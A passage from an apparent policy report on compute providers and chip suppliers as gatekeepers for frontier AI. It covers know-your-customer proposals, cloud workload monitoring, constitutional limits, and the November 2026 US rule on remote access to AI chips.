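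## Cloud and data-center operators as gatekeepers

Indosat ran the servers in Jakarta, so it could see how many chips each customer used and for how long, and it could lock INF Tech out without touching the hardware.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and the few companies able to train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones). Regulators would still deal with developers directly, but would no longer have to rely on what developers chose to report.

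### Four roles for a compute provider

As a securer, the provider protects a developer's model weights and trade secrets from theft. It guards the building, updates its machines' firmware, runs firewalls and keeps customers' systems apart. Heim and colleagues thought these measures were enough to stop most opportunists if customers also secured their own software, but would almost certainly not stop state-backed hackers. The customer would be the victim of a theft, so the provider already has a commercial reason to prevent one.

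A cloud provider acting as a record keeper logs who rented which machines and when. If a model later causes harm, investigators can use the records to trace who trained it. This is the easiest role technically, because providers already keep most of this information for billing and fraud prevention.

A verifier checks what customers say about themselves. Suppose a developer has to notify the government before a very large training run but tells its cloud provider that it is only training several small models. The provider can compare that statement with the activity on its machines.

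An enforcer slows, limits or ends a customer's access. Only this role is gatekeeping in Kraakman's sense, though the enforcer needs information from a record keeper or verifier to know when to act. Providers can already close accounts, but they can't pick out one dangerous model on a customer's servers without looking at its code or data. If a startup runs nine harmless models and one that spreads like a computer worm, the provider may have to shut down all ten.

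### What a provider can see

| Information | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | How a customer can mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents, payment details and internet addresses | Who opened the account, and sometimes who owns the company | What the customer will compute | Forged papers, shell companies |
| Billing records | The type and number of chips, and the hours rented | Whether the customer ran one large job or many small ones | Renting from several providers |
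| Power use and network traffic | Whether a job looks like training or like running a finished model | What the model is for | Disguising the job, which wastes computing power |
| Code and data | What the customer is training, and on what | Who will eventually use the model | Encryption |

A cloud provider can use billing records to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed a job normally achieves and the rental time in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 40 percent of peak speed for 30 days, perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The customer may have split these operations among 20 small models, so the figure is an upper limit for any one model.

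In workload classification, a cloud provider tries to work out what kind of job a customer is running. A frontier training run in 2024 used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet, whereas a model answering the public's questions exchanges data with the internet all day. Providers often already measure chip use and network traffic to keep their machines running well.

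Heim and colleagues cite research in which software was 95 percent accurate at telling apart AI jobs built on ten model designs. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the software. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. If a provider runs 10,000 jobs, and ten of them are large training runs concealed by customers, software with that error rate would flag nine or ten of those, along with about 500 other jobs by mistake.

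A size threshold helps here, as it does when screening customers. If only 200 of the jobs use enough chips for a frontier training run, the false alarms fall to about ten, few enough that the provider could ask each flagged customer for an explanation.

None of this reveals a customer's purpose. A vaccine company and a weapons laboratory could train similar models on similar virus data, and their power use would look the same. Heim and colleagues ruled out giving providers routine access to code and data. They hoped instead that confidential computing would help, which runs a job in a sealed part of the chip that even the provider can't see into. In principle, the chip can certify a single fact, such as whether the customer trained on a particular dataset, and keep everything else secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this for checking AI training in commercial use.

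### Know-your-customer checks for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), an earlier plan focused on identity, proposed that American providers check any customer renting enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. The provider would verify the company, its directors and its owners, ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, investigate anyone the customer was subletting it to. It would report customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as those whose source of money was unclear.

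Customers don't always know how much compute they will use, so the provider would keep a running total and issue warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less or far more than the threshold.

A high threshold also keeps the checks cheap relative to what the customer is spending. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a $50,000 background check would have added 0.1% to the cost. The same check would double the cost of a $50,000 deal.

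President Biden's 2023 order on AI adopted the idea of a threshold but set it at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, to cover the next generation of models. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach it. The 2,300 chips in Jakarta were newer, but even if each did the work of three H100s, INF Tech would have needed well over a year to reach it. A scheme that covers only frontier training would have missed the INF Tech deal, which did much to draw attention to rented chips.

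American policy has since shifted its focus from the size of the training run toward the customer's nationality, most recently in the November 2026 rule. Egan and Heim had opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because it would drive them to other suppliers, where the United States could no longer see what they were doing. Curl and Rozenshtein note that Egan and Heim argued in 2025 that America should rent AI chips to China rather than sell them, since a provider keeps more control over a chip it rents out.

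### What Microsoft learned without reading anything

A cloud company can cut off a customer in the middle of a job, but the effect depends on the timing. A customer that loses access early in a training run may have to start again elsewhere, while one that has saved its progress loses only time. Once a customer has downloaded the finished weights, closing its account won't stop it from running the model on somebody else's machines.

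Microsoft's dispute with Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, is a rare public example of how a provider investigates a customer. On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud for mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defense ministry (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

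Smith said Microsoft had never looked at the ministry's content, according to JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*. The company had reviewed its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

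Microsoft could therefore learn a good deal from its own business records, but journalists had told it what to look for. The records could show that a military customer was storing data in the Netherlands, but not whether the files were intercepted phone calls or training videos. Without such a tip, a provider searching thousands of accounts would have found it much harder to recognise the same evidence as suspicious.

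Unit 8200 also had time to prepare. BHRRC's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, quoting *The Guardian*, says the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, well before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper, so the case doesn't establish whether another large American provider accepted the unit as a customer.

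No law required Microsoft to act. As in Amazon's dispute with Parler, a private company was deciding whom to serve, and Smith told employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country". In June 2026, *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (אדלסון, 2026) reported that Microsoft would check its dealings with security agencies worldwide more strictly and give employees new ways to raise concerns. The new ways to raise concerns may matter more, because engineers who work with a customer often know things that don't appear in billing records.

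### Where a refused customer can go

Customers who need more chips are probably less likely to find another supplier after a refusal. Few companies can supply 60,000 advanced chips at once, and a customer who wants that many usually has to ask in advance and negotiate with a sales team. A refusal could delay such a customer by months. Someone who needs 200 chips has many more suppliers to choose from, including smaller clouds that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave and Lambda.

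These smaller cloud companies collect much the same information about their customers as the large ones, so they could perform similar checks, but they may have less incentive to do so. A young company with debt and unused servers has more reason than Amazon to accept a questionable customer. A costly screening duty would also burden such a company more, which could leave even more of the market to the largest firms.

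Other customers could go abroad. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers with enough power for a large training run in 2023. American companies owned most of them, but about a quarter of all data centers were in Europe, and any government could attract business by requiring fewer checks on customers. Egan and Heim would start with diplomacy and, if that failed, threaten to withhold American chips from countries and companies that refused to take part. A duty on American clouds would then depend on export controls to keep customers from avoiding it by using foreign clouds.

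A customer can also split its work between providers. Suppose it needs 60,000 chips for 90 days and rents them from three companies in turn, for 30 days each, moving its partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider sees only a third of the total computation. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers monitor the rate of use as well as the total, since using 60,000 chips is conspicuous even for a month.

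They also argued that splitting training across providers is harder than it looks. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above current models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below it. This is a good argument about companies trying to build the next generation, but it is much weaker for a developer content to match last year's best model, who might need only two or three providers.

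Providers could catch more of these customers by sharing information, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without revealing the rest. It would miss a customer who used a different shell company at each provider, unless both lists included the real owner.

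### When the cloud company owns or funds the developer

Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to companies, such as Google and Meta, that train models in their own data centers, so that these companies couldn't escape the rules by saying they had no customer. The rules would still produce useful records. But a company can't be relied on to cut off its own access to computing, so the rules would amount to ordinary regulation of a developer, and the government would have to send its own inspectors.

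Developers that rent their compute are often not independent of their cloud providers either. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

Suppose a cloud company owns a tenth of a developer worth $300 billion. If reporting a violation would reduce the developer's value by 10 percent, the cloud company would lose $3 billion on its shares, plus any rent it lost. The $10 million penalty that was enough to make the cloud company in the earlier examples check its customers would make no difference here. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in these partnerships, because both companies gain from faster progress.

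Proposed safeguards against compute providers favouring their AI partners include a whistleblower scheme, outside inspections, operating licences for the providers and limits on the closest partnerships. Whistleblowing is the most promising in the short term, since a large training run involves many employees who could report a problem, while breaking up a partnership could take years. But the developers with such partnerships also train the most capable models, so compute providers are least reliable as gatekeepers for the models Heim and colleagues most wanted them to oversee.

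An independent developer has the opposite worry, that detailed monitoring will expose its training techniques and other trade secrets to a competitor. Curl and Rozenshtein add that officials with broad power to cut off compute could use that power against companies the governing party dislikes.

### How far the Constitution lets a provider look

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict searches a company conducts for its own reasons, but it does apply if the company is really working for the government. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines when that would be true of a compute provider.

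Federal appeals courts use several tests. Some courts ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. Others ask whether the government compelled the search, whether the company and the government cooperated, or whether the company was performing a public function.

Lu compares monitoring compute with scanning for images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report any such images they discover but doesn't require them to search. Google scanned users' files anyway, and an appeals court held that this did not make it a government agent, because no statute compelled the scanning. Facebook avoided being treated as a government agent by stating that it had an independent business purpose for its monitoring. A cloud provider could also claim a business purpose for enforcing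 its terms of service, but not for inspecting training data only because a new law required it to.

Privacy protection also depends on the type of information. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because the phone company records them for its own business. Lu thinks courts would treat chip-hours and payment details the same way. She thinks encrypted training data would probably keep its protection, because it is more like the contents of a locked container. No court has settled this, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is closer to translating it into another language, which doesn't create a reasonable expectation of privacy.

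The First Amendment raises a separate problem, because it limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually allow laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts, but they might be stricter about a law that required a provider to judge whether a customer's model could help criminals. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech. The FBI's 2016 demand that Apple unlock a dead attacker's iPhone raised that question, but the FBI got into the phone another way before a court could fully resolve it.

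| Duty on the provider | Likely treatment, on Lu's analysis |
|---|---|
| Report names, payments and chip-hours | Probably lawful |
| Report a malicious training run it already knows about | Probably doesn't make it a government agent |
| Judge what every large model could be used for | Courts may apply a stricter free-speech test |
| Search customers' encrypted data | May make it a government agent, so the search may need a warrant |
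| Build a way around its own encryption | Probably unconstitutional |

If automated monitoring flags a training run and officials open the customer's files before anyone at the provider has, they may learn more than the provider did, and so go beyond its private search. Appeals courts disagree about this in cases involving images. A provider might therefore need an employee to review each alarm, which would make false alarms more expensive.

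These limits matter most for American customers. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen with no real ties to the United States from a search of his homes in Mexico. A Chinese company would therefore have a weak Fourth Amendment claim if its data were searched on a server in Indonesia, though the answer is less clear for a server in Virginia.

When customers are domestic, the constitutional limits favour a weak duty on providers. A law that makes providers report only what they already know is fairly safe from constitutional challenge, but it gives them a reason not to find out more. Requiring them to collect and keep ordinary business records would avoid much of this problem, because the records reveal a fair amount and customers have little constitutional claim to keep them private.

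### If dangerous models need less compute

All these schemes assume that dangerous work requires a lot of compute. Curl and Rozenshtein consider this a core weakness of controls on both chips and clouds, because more efficient methods could let developers reach the same capabilities with modest compute.

The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied the best-known evidence in early 2025, when a model built on its V3 system rivalled leading American ones. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters a model uses per token (a short piece of text) and by the number of tokens it trains on. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about 3 percent of the threshold in Biden's order. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that American export controls may have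 encouraged this efficiency by leaving Chinese researchers short of chips.

Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve, and Egan and Heim recommended regular reviews for that reason, but a lower threshold would cover more innocent customers. It would also have to be much lower to cover some of the models that worry biologists, which can be small and specialised. Biden's order set a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general one. But a provider can't see what data a customer is using, so it would have to take the customer's word for which threshold applied.

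A better reply is that new capabilities tend to appear first in the models that use the most compute. Suppose a new capability requires ten times the threshold amount of compute today, and the requirement halves every year. The requirement will fall below the threshold in a little over three years. Until then, the government knows who has the capability and can prepare vaccines or repair software before many more people get it.

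Companies also still behave as if compute were scarce. INF Tech's supplier spent about $100 million on servers well after DeepSeek's success, and in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew American officials' attention to how much compute Chinese firms were renting. This is good evidence that leading developers need large amounts of compute, but weak evidence about a terrorist group, which might need only a model that someone else has published.

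Such a group might still need compute to use the model on a large scale. Running thousands of copies to attack computer networks takes many chips, while asking one copy for help with a pathogen takes very few. Compute providers are therefore more likely to notice a large automated attack, or a state's attempt to train its own frontier model, than a small group seeking advice.

### Attempts to write the duty into law

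| Measure | Customers covered | Provider's main duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, January 2021 | Foreign | Verify and record identities | Left the details to a later rule |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Foreign, training very large models | Report the training run | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Foreign, including resellers' customers | Both of the above | Still a draft in autumn 2025 |
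| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Anyone renting enough compute to train a very large model | Identify customers, keep records and be able to shut them down | The governor vetoed it |

The 2021 order was a response to hackers who rented American servers under false names. The 2023 order also covered AI training and required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. This requirement applied to clusters whose machines had fast enough links between them and could together perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

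The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have implemented the customer checks in both orders. Cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and report any that trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses.

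The proposal did not say how a provider should work out what a model could do, and its examples of malicious activity ranged from attacks that overwhelm a website to misinformation. A provider worried about penalties would have had good reason to report every large training run. Critics said the identity checks would burden honest customers and do little to stop hackers.

In 2025 Trump revoked the order behind the training reports but left in place his own 2021 order, which is the legal basis for the identity checks. Lu still described the proposal as a draft in autumn 2025, and Curl and Rozenshtein reported no settled cloud KYC rule in March 2026.

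Even if fully implemented, the federal scheme would mostly have required providers to report on their customers. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the government could order a provider to restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but had no explicit power to make it stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model. The provider duties also covered only foreign customers. Domestic developers had to report their own large training runs, and no provider checked those reports.

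California's SB 1047 would have filled part of that gap. Before a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator of a large cluster would have had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was running. The bill did not specify when the operator should do so.

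Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The AI safety law that California passed a year later did not require cluster operators to check their customers.

Congress has concentrated on Chinese customers. A House bill introduced in July 2023 would have banned American support for the remote use of controlled chips in China or Macau, the kind of blanket ban Egan and Heim opposed. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS restrict remote access to a controlled chip much as it restricts the chip's export. The government could then regulate the rental directly instead of influencing it through the chips a data center buys.

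## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

In November 2026 BIS began to regulate rented chips without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act. It used an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. BIS has now narrowed that position by attaching a licence requirement to the chips a data center uses.

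Chip suppliers and data-center operators must do most of the customer checks. They have to find out who their customers are, and in some cases who their customers' customers are, before the government sees an application.

### Who needs a licence, and when

The rule covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It mainly targets companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. About two dozen countries are under embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. These companies appear in the table as "restricted companies".

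| Situation | Who needs a licence | When |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier knows the chips will go to a data center that gives restricted companies significant compute | The exporter, or whoever else ships or transfers the chips | Before the shipment or transfer |
| A data center starts serving such companies after it has the chips | The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer | Before the change |
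| A data center was already serving them when BIS published the rule | The data center | By February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect |
| Chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The exporter, or whoever else ships or transfers the chips | Before the shipment or transfer, unless the recipient is American |

BIS can regulate the chips in a Jakarta data center because its rules apply to a chip wherever it is. They cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. They also treat a change in a chip's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", which can require a licence even if nobody moves the chip. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not the company holding the chip took part in the original sale. The rules still apply if the chip is built into a foreign-made server, because BIS has ruled out its usual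 exemption for products with little American content.

Under this rule, Aivres would have needed a licence to ship its servers to Indosat in Indonesia, regardless of who was going to rent them. If Aivres had known about INF Tech, it would have needed a licence for that reason too. If INF Tech had become a customer only after delivery, Indosat would have had to apply for a licence.

Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States appear to fall outside the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the restriction applies to overseas data centers, and a sale from Nvidia to a data center in Virginia is not an export. The government can inspect and penalise an operator in Virginia more easily than one in Jakarta, but it still has no settled rule requiring the Virginia operator to check who its customers are.

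Violations carry the ordinary penalties of export law. Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives the maximum civil fine as $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and BIS can also cut a company off from trade in American-controlled goods. On a sale of about $100 million, the size of the Jakarta deal, the civil fine could reach $200 million. A seller expecting a $10 million profit would lose money on average by breaking the rule if the chance of paying the full fine were more than 5 percent. For a data center that needs new chips every few years, losing access to them could cost more than the fine.

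### What a supplier has to know

The first licence requirement in the table depends on the supplier's "knowledge". The Export Administration Regulations define this to include certainty, near certainty, and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning more.

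Suppose a server maker's salesman hears that an Indonesian buyer already has a tenant in Shanghai for most of the chips. If the salesman ships without asking who the tenant is, BIS has a good argument that the company knew. If the buyer instead shows the company a fake contract with a hospital, and nothing else seems odd, the company probably did not know, even though the chips end up serving a restricted company.

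This is liability based on knowledge, and deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. It is much stricter than the Supreme Court's test in *Cox*, because a supplier can be liable without intending or encouraging anything. It also goes a little further than the test from patent cases, because ignoring a warning can be enough.

The definition still leaves a gap that a negligence rule would close. A supplier that asks no questions and receives no warnings may not have "knowledge", however careless it was. BIS has tried to close the gap by telling companies that complying involves "robust due diligence". How close this moves the rule to a negligence standard depends on whether BIS treats a skipped check as deliberate avoidance. A company will find it harder to claim innocence if BIS had publicly asked for the check it skipped.

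For the five named countries, whether a supplier needs a licence does not depend on what it knows or intends. A supplier that ships to a Thai-owned data center without one breaks the rule even if every tenant is a Thai hospital.

### The threshold, converted into chips

"Significant" compute means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP.

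| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips below the threshold | Chips that exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 758 | 759 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 334 |

The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, like the 2,300 chips in Jakarta. If each of the Jakarta chips had a TPP of 36,000, their combined TPP was almost seven times the threshold.

The threshold is low compared with earlier ones. A customer would have needed tens of thousands of H100s for 90 days to reach the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, at least 40 times as many chips as the new one takes. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says the new threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. But only compute that goes to restricted companies counts towards it, so a data center with 50,000 chips and no restricted customers stays below it.

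BIS also uses TPP, which is a rate of computation, while Biden's 2023 order counted the total operations in a training run. A rate is easier to enforce because an operator knows how many chips it is renting out when it signs the contract and doesn't have to keep a running total.

The drawback is that a customer willing to wait can still do a lot of computing below the limit. In a little over four months, a company with 758 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could perform as many operations as it took to train DeepSeek's V3 model. V3 came out at the end of 2024, so this would not produce a frontier model in 2026, but the company would need no licence and could start another run when it finished.

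A company can also stay below the limit by splitting its work across unconnected data centers. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s at each of five unconnected sites would have 3,500 chips without exceeding the threshold at any of them. It couldn't easily use them all for one training run, since connecting the sites might make them count as linked. But it could still train five smaller models, or run thousands of copies of a finished one.

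Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted companies from the rest. This is sensible legal advice, but an operator could also use the separation to keep each group of chips just under the limit.

### Checking owners, and taking a customer's word for the purpose

As part of the required checks, the supplier must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control of the customer by someone in a restricted country. This is broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Chinese firm owns a third of a cloud customer in Singapore, that stake alone does not make the customer a restricted company, but the supplier must find out about it and consider who really controls the customer.

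Sellers should already have been doing much of this. BIS has required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies since 2023, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in 2026 that exporters needed procedures to identify a buyer's parent before shipping. The biggest change is that sellers must now also check the companies that rent from the buyer, including those that rent through a middleman.

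Ownership can be hard to trace. The law firm Parker Poe (2026), writing about a separate BIS rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, warned that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may bar companies from obtaining the ownership data that BIS wants. A Chinese-owned startup in Singapore could then have to choose between losing its supplier and breaking Chinese law, unless it lied and named a local director as the owner.

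A customer's headquarters is still much easier to check than its purpose. At $2 an hour per chip, an invented but plausible price, 759 H100s cost about $13 million a year to rent. The $50,000 background check from the earlier examples would add about 0.4 percent to that. The rule therefore meets the cost part of Kraakman's fourth condition fairly well, at least for large customers with honest documents.

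The rule works less well where it depends on what the chips are used for. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considered them less of a security threat. ByteDance could presumably rent thousands of chips abroad to recommend videos, but somebody would have to get a licence before it could use them to train a leading language model. The same chips can do both, and signs of a long training run wouldn't show which one was happening, because recommender systems need training too. The exemption spares a large amount of harmless business, but it also gives Chinese internet companies a lawful explanation for having the chips.

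### Five countries, and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The Information reported that Norway and South Africa were also under consideration shortly before the announcement, according to a summary in 황's *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule does not give the evidence for each country. That makes it hard for a listed government to know what would get it removed.

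A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in these countries without the country-based licence. In return, it must accept monthly reports on the shipments, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian operator buying 100 H100s for a local hospital would therefore generally need a licence, while an American cloud company could install 10,000 nearby without one. The American company would still need a licence to rent a significant share of them to Chinese customers.

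The difference makes sense for enforcement, because American courts can reach the parent company and its assets. But it also gives large American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals, which will wait longer for chips even if they have never had a Chinese customer.

The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which President Biden's administration had published in its last week in office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world, with easier terms for close allies. It would also have controlled exports of the private weights of some advanced models. BIS never enforced the framework, and announced in May 2025 that it would not. The 2026 rule removes most of it, including the control on weights, but keeps the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips that the new licence requirement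 depends on.

The replacement burdens far fewer countries, but it also makes screening by private firms more important. Outside the five countries and those already under older controls, BIS may never learn of a sale unless the supplier recognises that the sale needs a licence.

### Where a refused customer can go

A Chinese company that a Malaysian data center turns away can't simply go to a laxer one in another country, because the restriction on renting to Chinese companies applies abroad generally. The large number of data centers matters little, since nearly all of those with leading chips depend on the same few American designers. The rule's main strength under Kraakman's third condition is that it uses the scarcity of chips to regulate the more crowded market for renting them.

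The protection varies by country, though. Before a local operator in Malaysia can buy chips, an official has to review the application and can ask who the tenants will be. If the same operator builds in Norway, officials may never see the sale, and the protection then depends on what the supplier knows. Gatekeeper shopping will probably move towards countries where suppliers don't have to apply.

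BIS has threatened governments as well as firms to prevent evasion. If a country tolerates it, the United States may restrict imports from that country, require licences for its chips or downgrade its status under the export rules. BIS may also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List. The threats had some effect early on. Huxiu reports that Indonesia promised to enforce the rule and that Singapore was seeking trusted access to chips. Malaysia was considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (박, 2026). Such oversight may prove more useful than the threat of a fine, because a Malaysian inspector can visit a data center in Johor far more easily than an American one can.

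Refused customers can also buy chips instead of renting them. Baker McKenzie explains that under a January 2026 policy on sales to China, BIS reviews applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Rentals now get case-by-case review too.

The best argument for the rule is that it treats rented and sold chips more consistently. Until November, a Chinese company could rent, without any review, a chip that it needed a licence to buy, and BIS reasonably calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". But a rented chip is safer for the US than a sold one, because the operator can still cut off the customer. If BIS refused most rentals and approved many sales, it would push Chinese companies towards buying chips, which would give it less control over their use. It could avoid this by approving some rentals on condition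 that the operator keeps records and reports what the customer does. As of early December 2026, BIS had yet to make most of the licensing decisions that would show which approach it favours.

### The harms it covers and the harms it leaves out

BIS justifies the rule by citing Chinese and other foreign use of AI for weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation. Most of these uses meet Kraakman's first two conditions. The harm is serious, American prosecutors can't reach a military laboratory in China, and the company that rents computing power to the laboratory gets paid whatever the laboratory uses it for.

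However, the rule sorts customers by where they are headquartered, which is a rough guide to who will do harm. INF Tech said it was building AI for finance and health care, and the rule covers a Chinese hospital group as well as a Chinese missile designer. It does not cover an extremist group with a company in Ireland or an American developer that trains a dangerous model carelessly, so both can rent as many chips as they can pay for.

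Some of the harms on BIS's list need little compute. A propaganda office can generate convincing posts with a published model on a handful of chips totaling far less than 12,000,000 TPP.

### Lenders, critics and the agency that has to enforce it

The first clear effect was on lending. Within a week of the rule taking effect, banks and funds had slowed or paused financing for Asian data centers that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though nobody had reported a cancellation. Banks also began asking for clauses on export controls.

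BIS had not named lenders as gatekeepers, but a bank acts as one when it won't finance a building until it knows who the tenant is. Banks may be good at this, since they have to study a tenant's ability to pay before lending hundreds of millions of dollars. The delays also point to a risk of over-blocking. A bank gains little from a project that BIS might eventually license and could lose the whole loan on one that BIS refuses, so it has reason to hold back even when the tenant is harmless.

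Data-center companies in Southeast Asia have the most to lose. Garcia Herrero writes that Chinese firms dominate the rental market there. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that tighter American rules would weaken demand for AI computing at existing and planned data centers, with Malaysia particularly exposed. Local operators with no Chinese tenants also have to apply for licences, so a supporter could not justify the whole burden by saying that the rule is meant to reduce Chinese demand.

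Existing services also pose a fairness problem. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, BIS said in May 2026 that data centers which might have received chips without a required licence did not have to stop using them until further notice. Six months later it gave those already serving restricted companies 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Applying within the 90 days is not enough, so even an operator that files promptly depends on how quickly BIS works. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable", which suggests that lawsuits may follow.

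Johnson reports that BIS relied on a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual notice and comment, so operators had no chance to object beforehand. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how linked sites are added together to reach it to be key subjects for industry.

The more basic doubt is whether BIS can enforce the rule. Bureaucracy Times raises the questions of how much of the diversion problem new licences will solve, compared with better enforcement of the old ones, and how anyone will measure success. Every sale to a local operator in five countries now requires an application, and reviewing these could take staff away from finding operators who never apply. Officials will usually need a tip or the operator's own records to catch an unlicensed rental, because nobody can tell from the street whether chips are rented to a customer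 in Shanghai or a bank in Jakarta.

It is also unclear how committed BIS is to the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work on the rule and written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication, The Next Web, that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Days earlier, Axios had reported that President Trump wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, was holding it up. If that report is right, data center operators may reasonably wonder how hard BIS will look for violations, and a firm that expects little enforcement has less reason to turn away a customer worth $13 million a year.

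## Model developers, model hosts and auditors as gatekeepers

A fraudster who wants a chatbot to write phishing emails needs only an account, not chips or a data center, so the BIS rule does nothing about that person. The company running the model can read the requests, refuse them and close the account. A model's developer or host is therefore a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense when a customer misuses the model.

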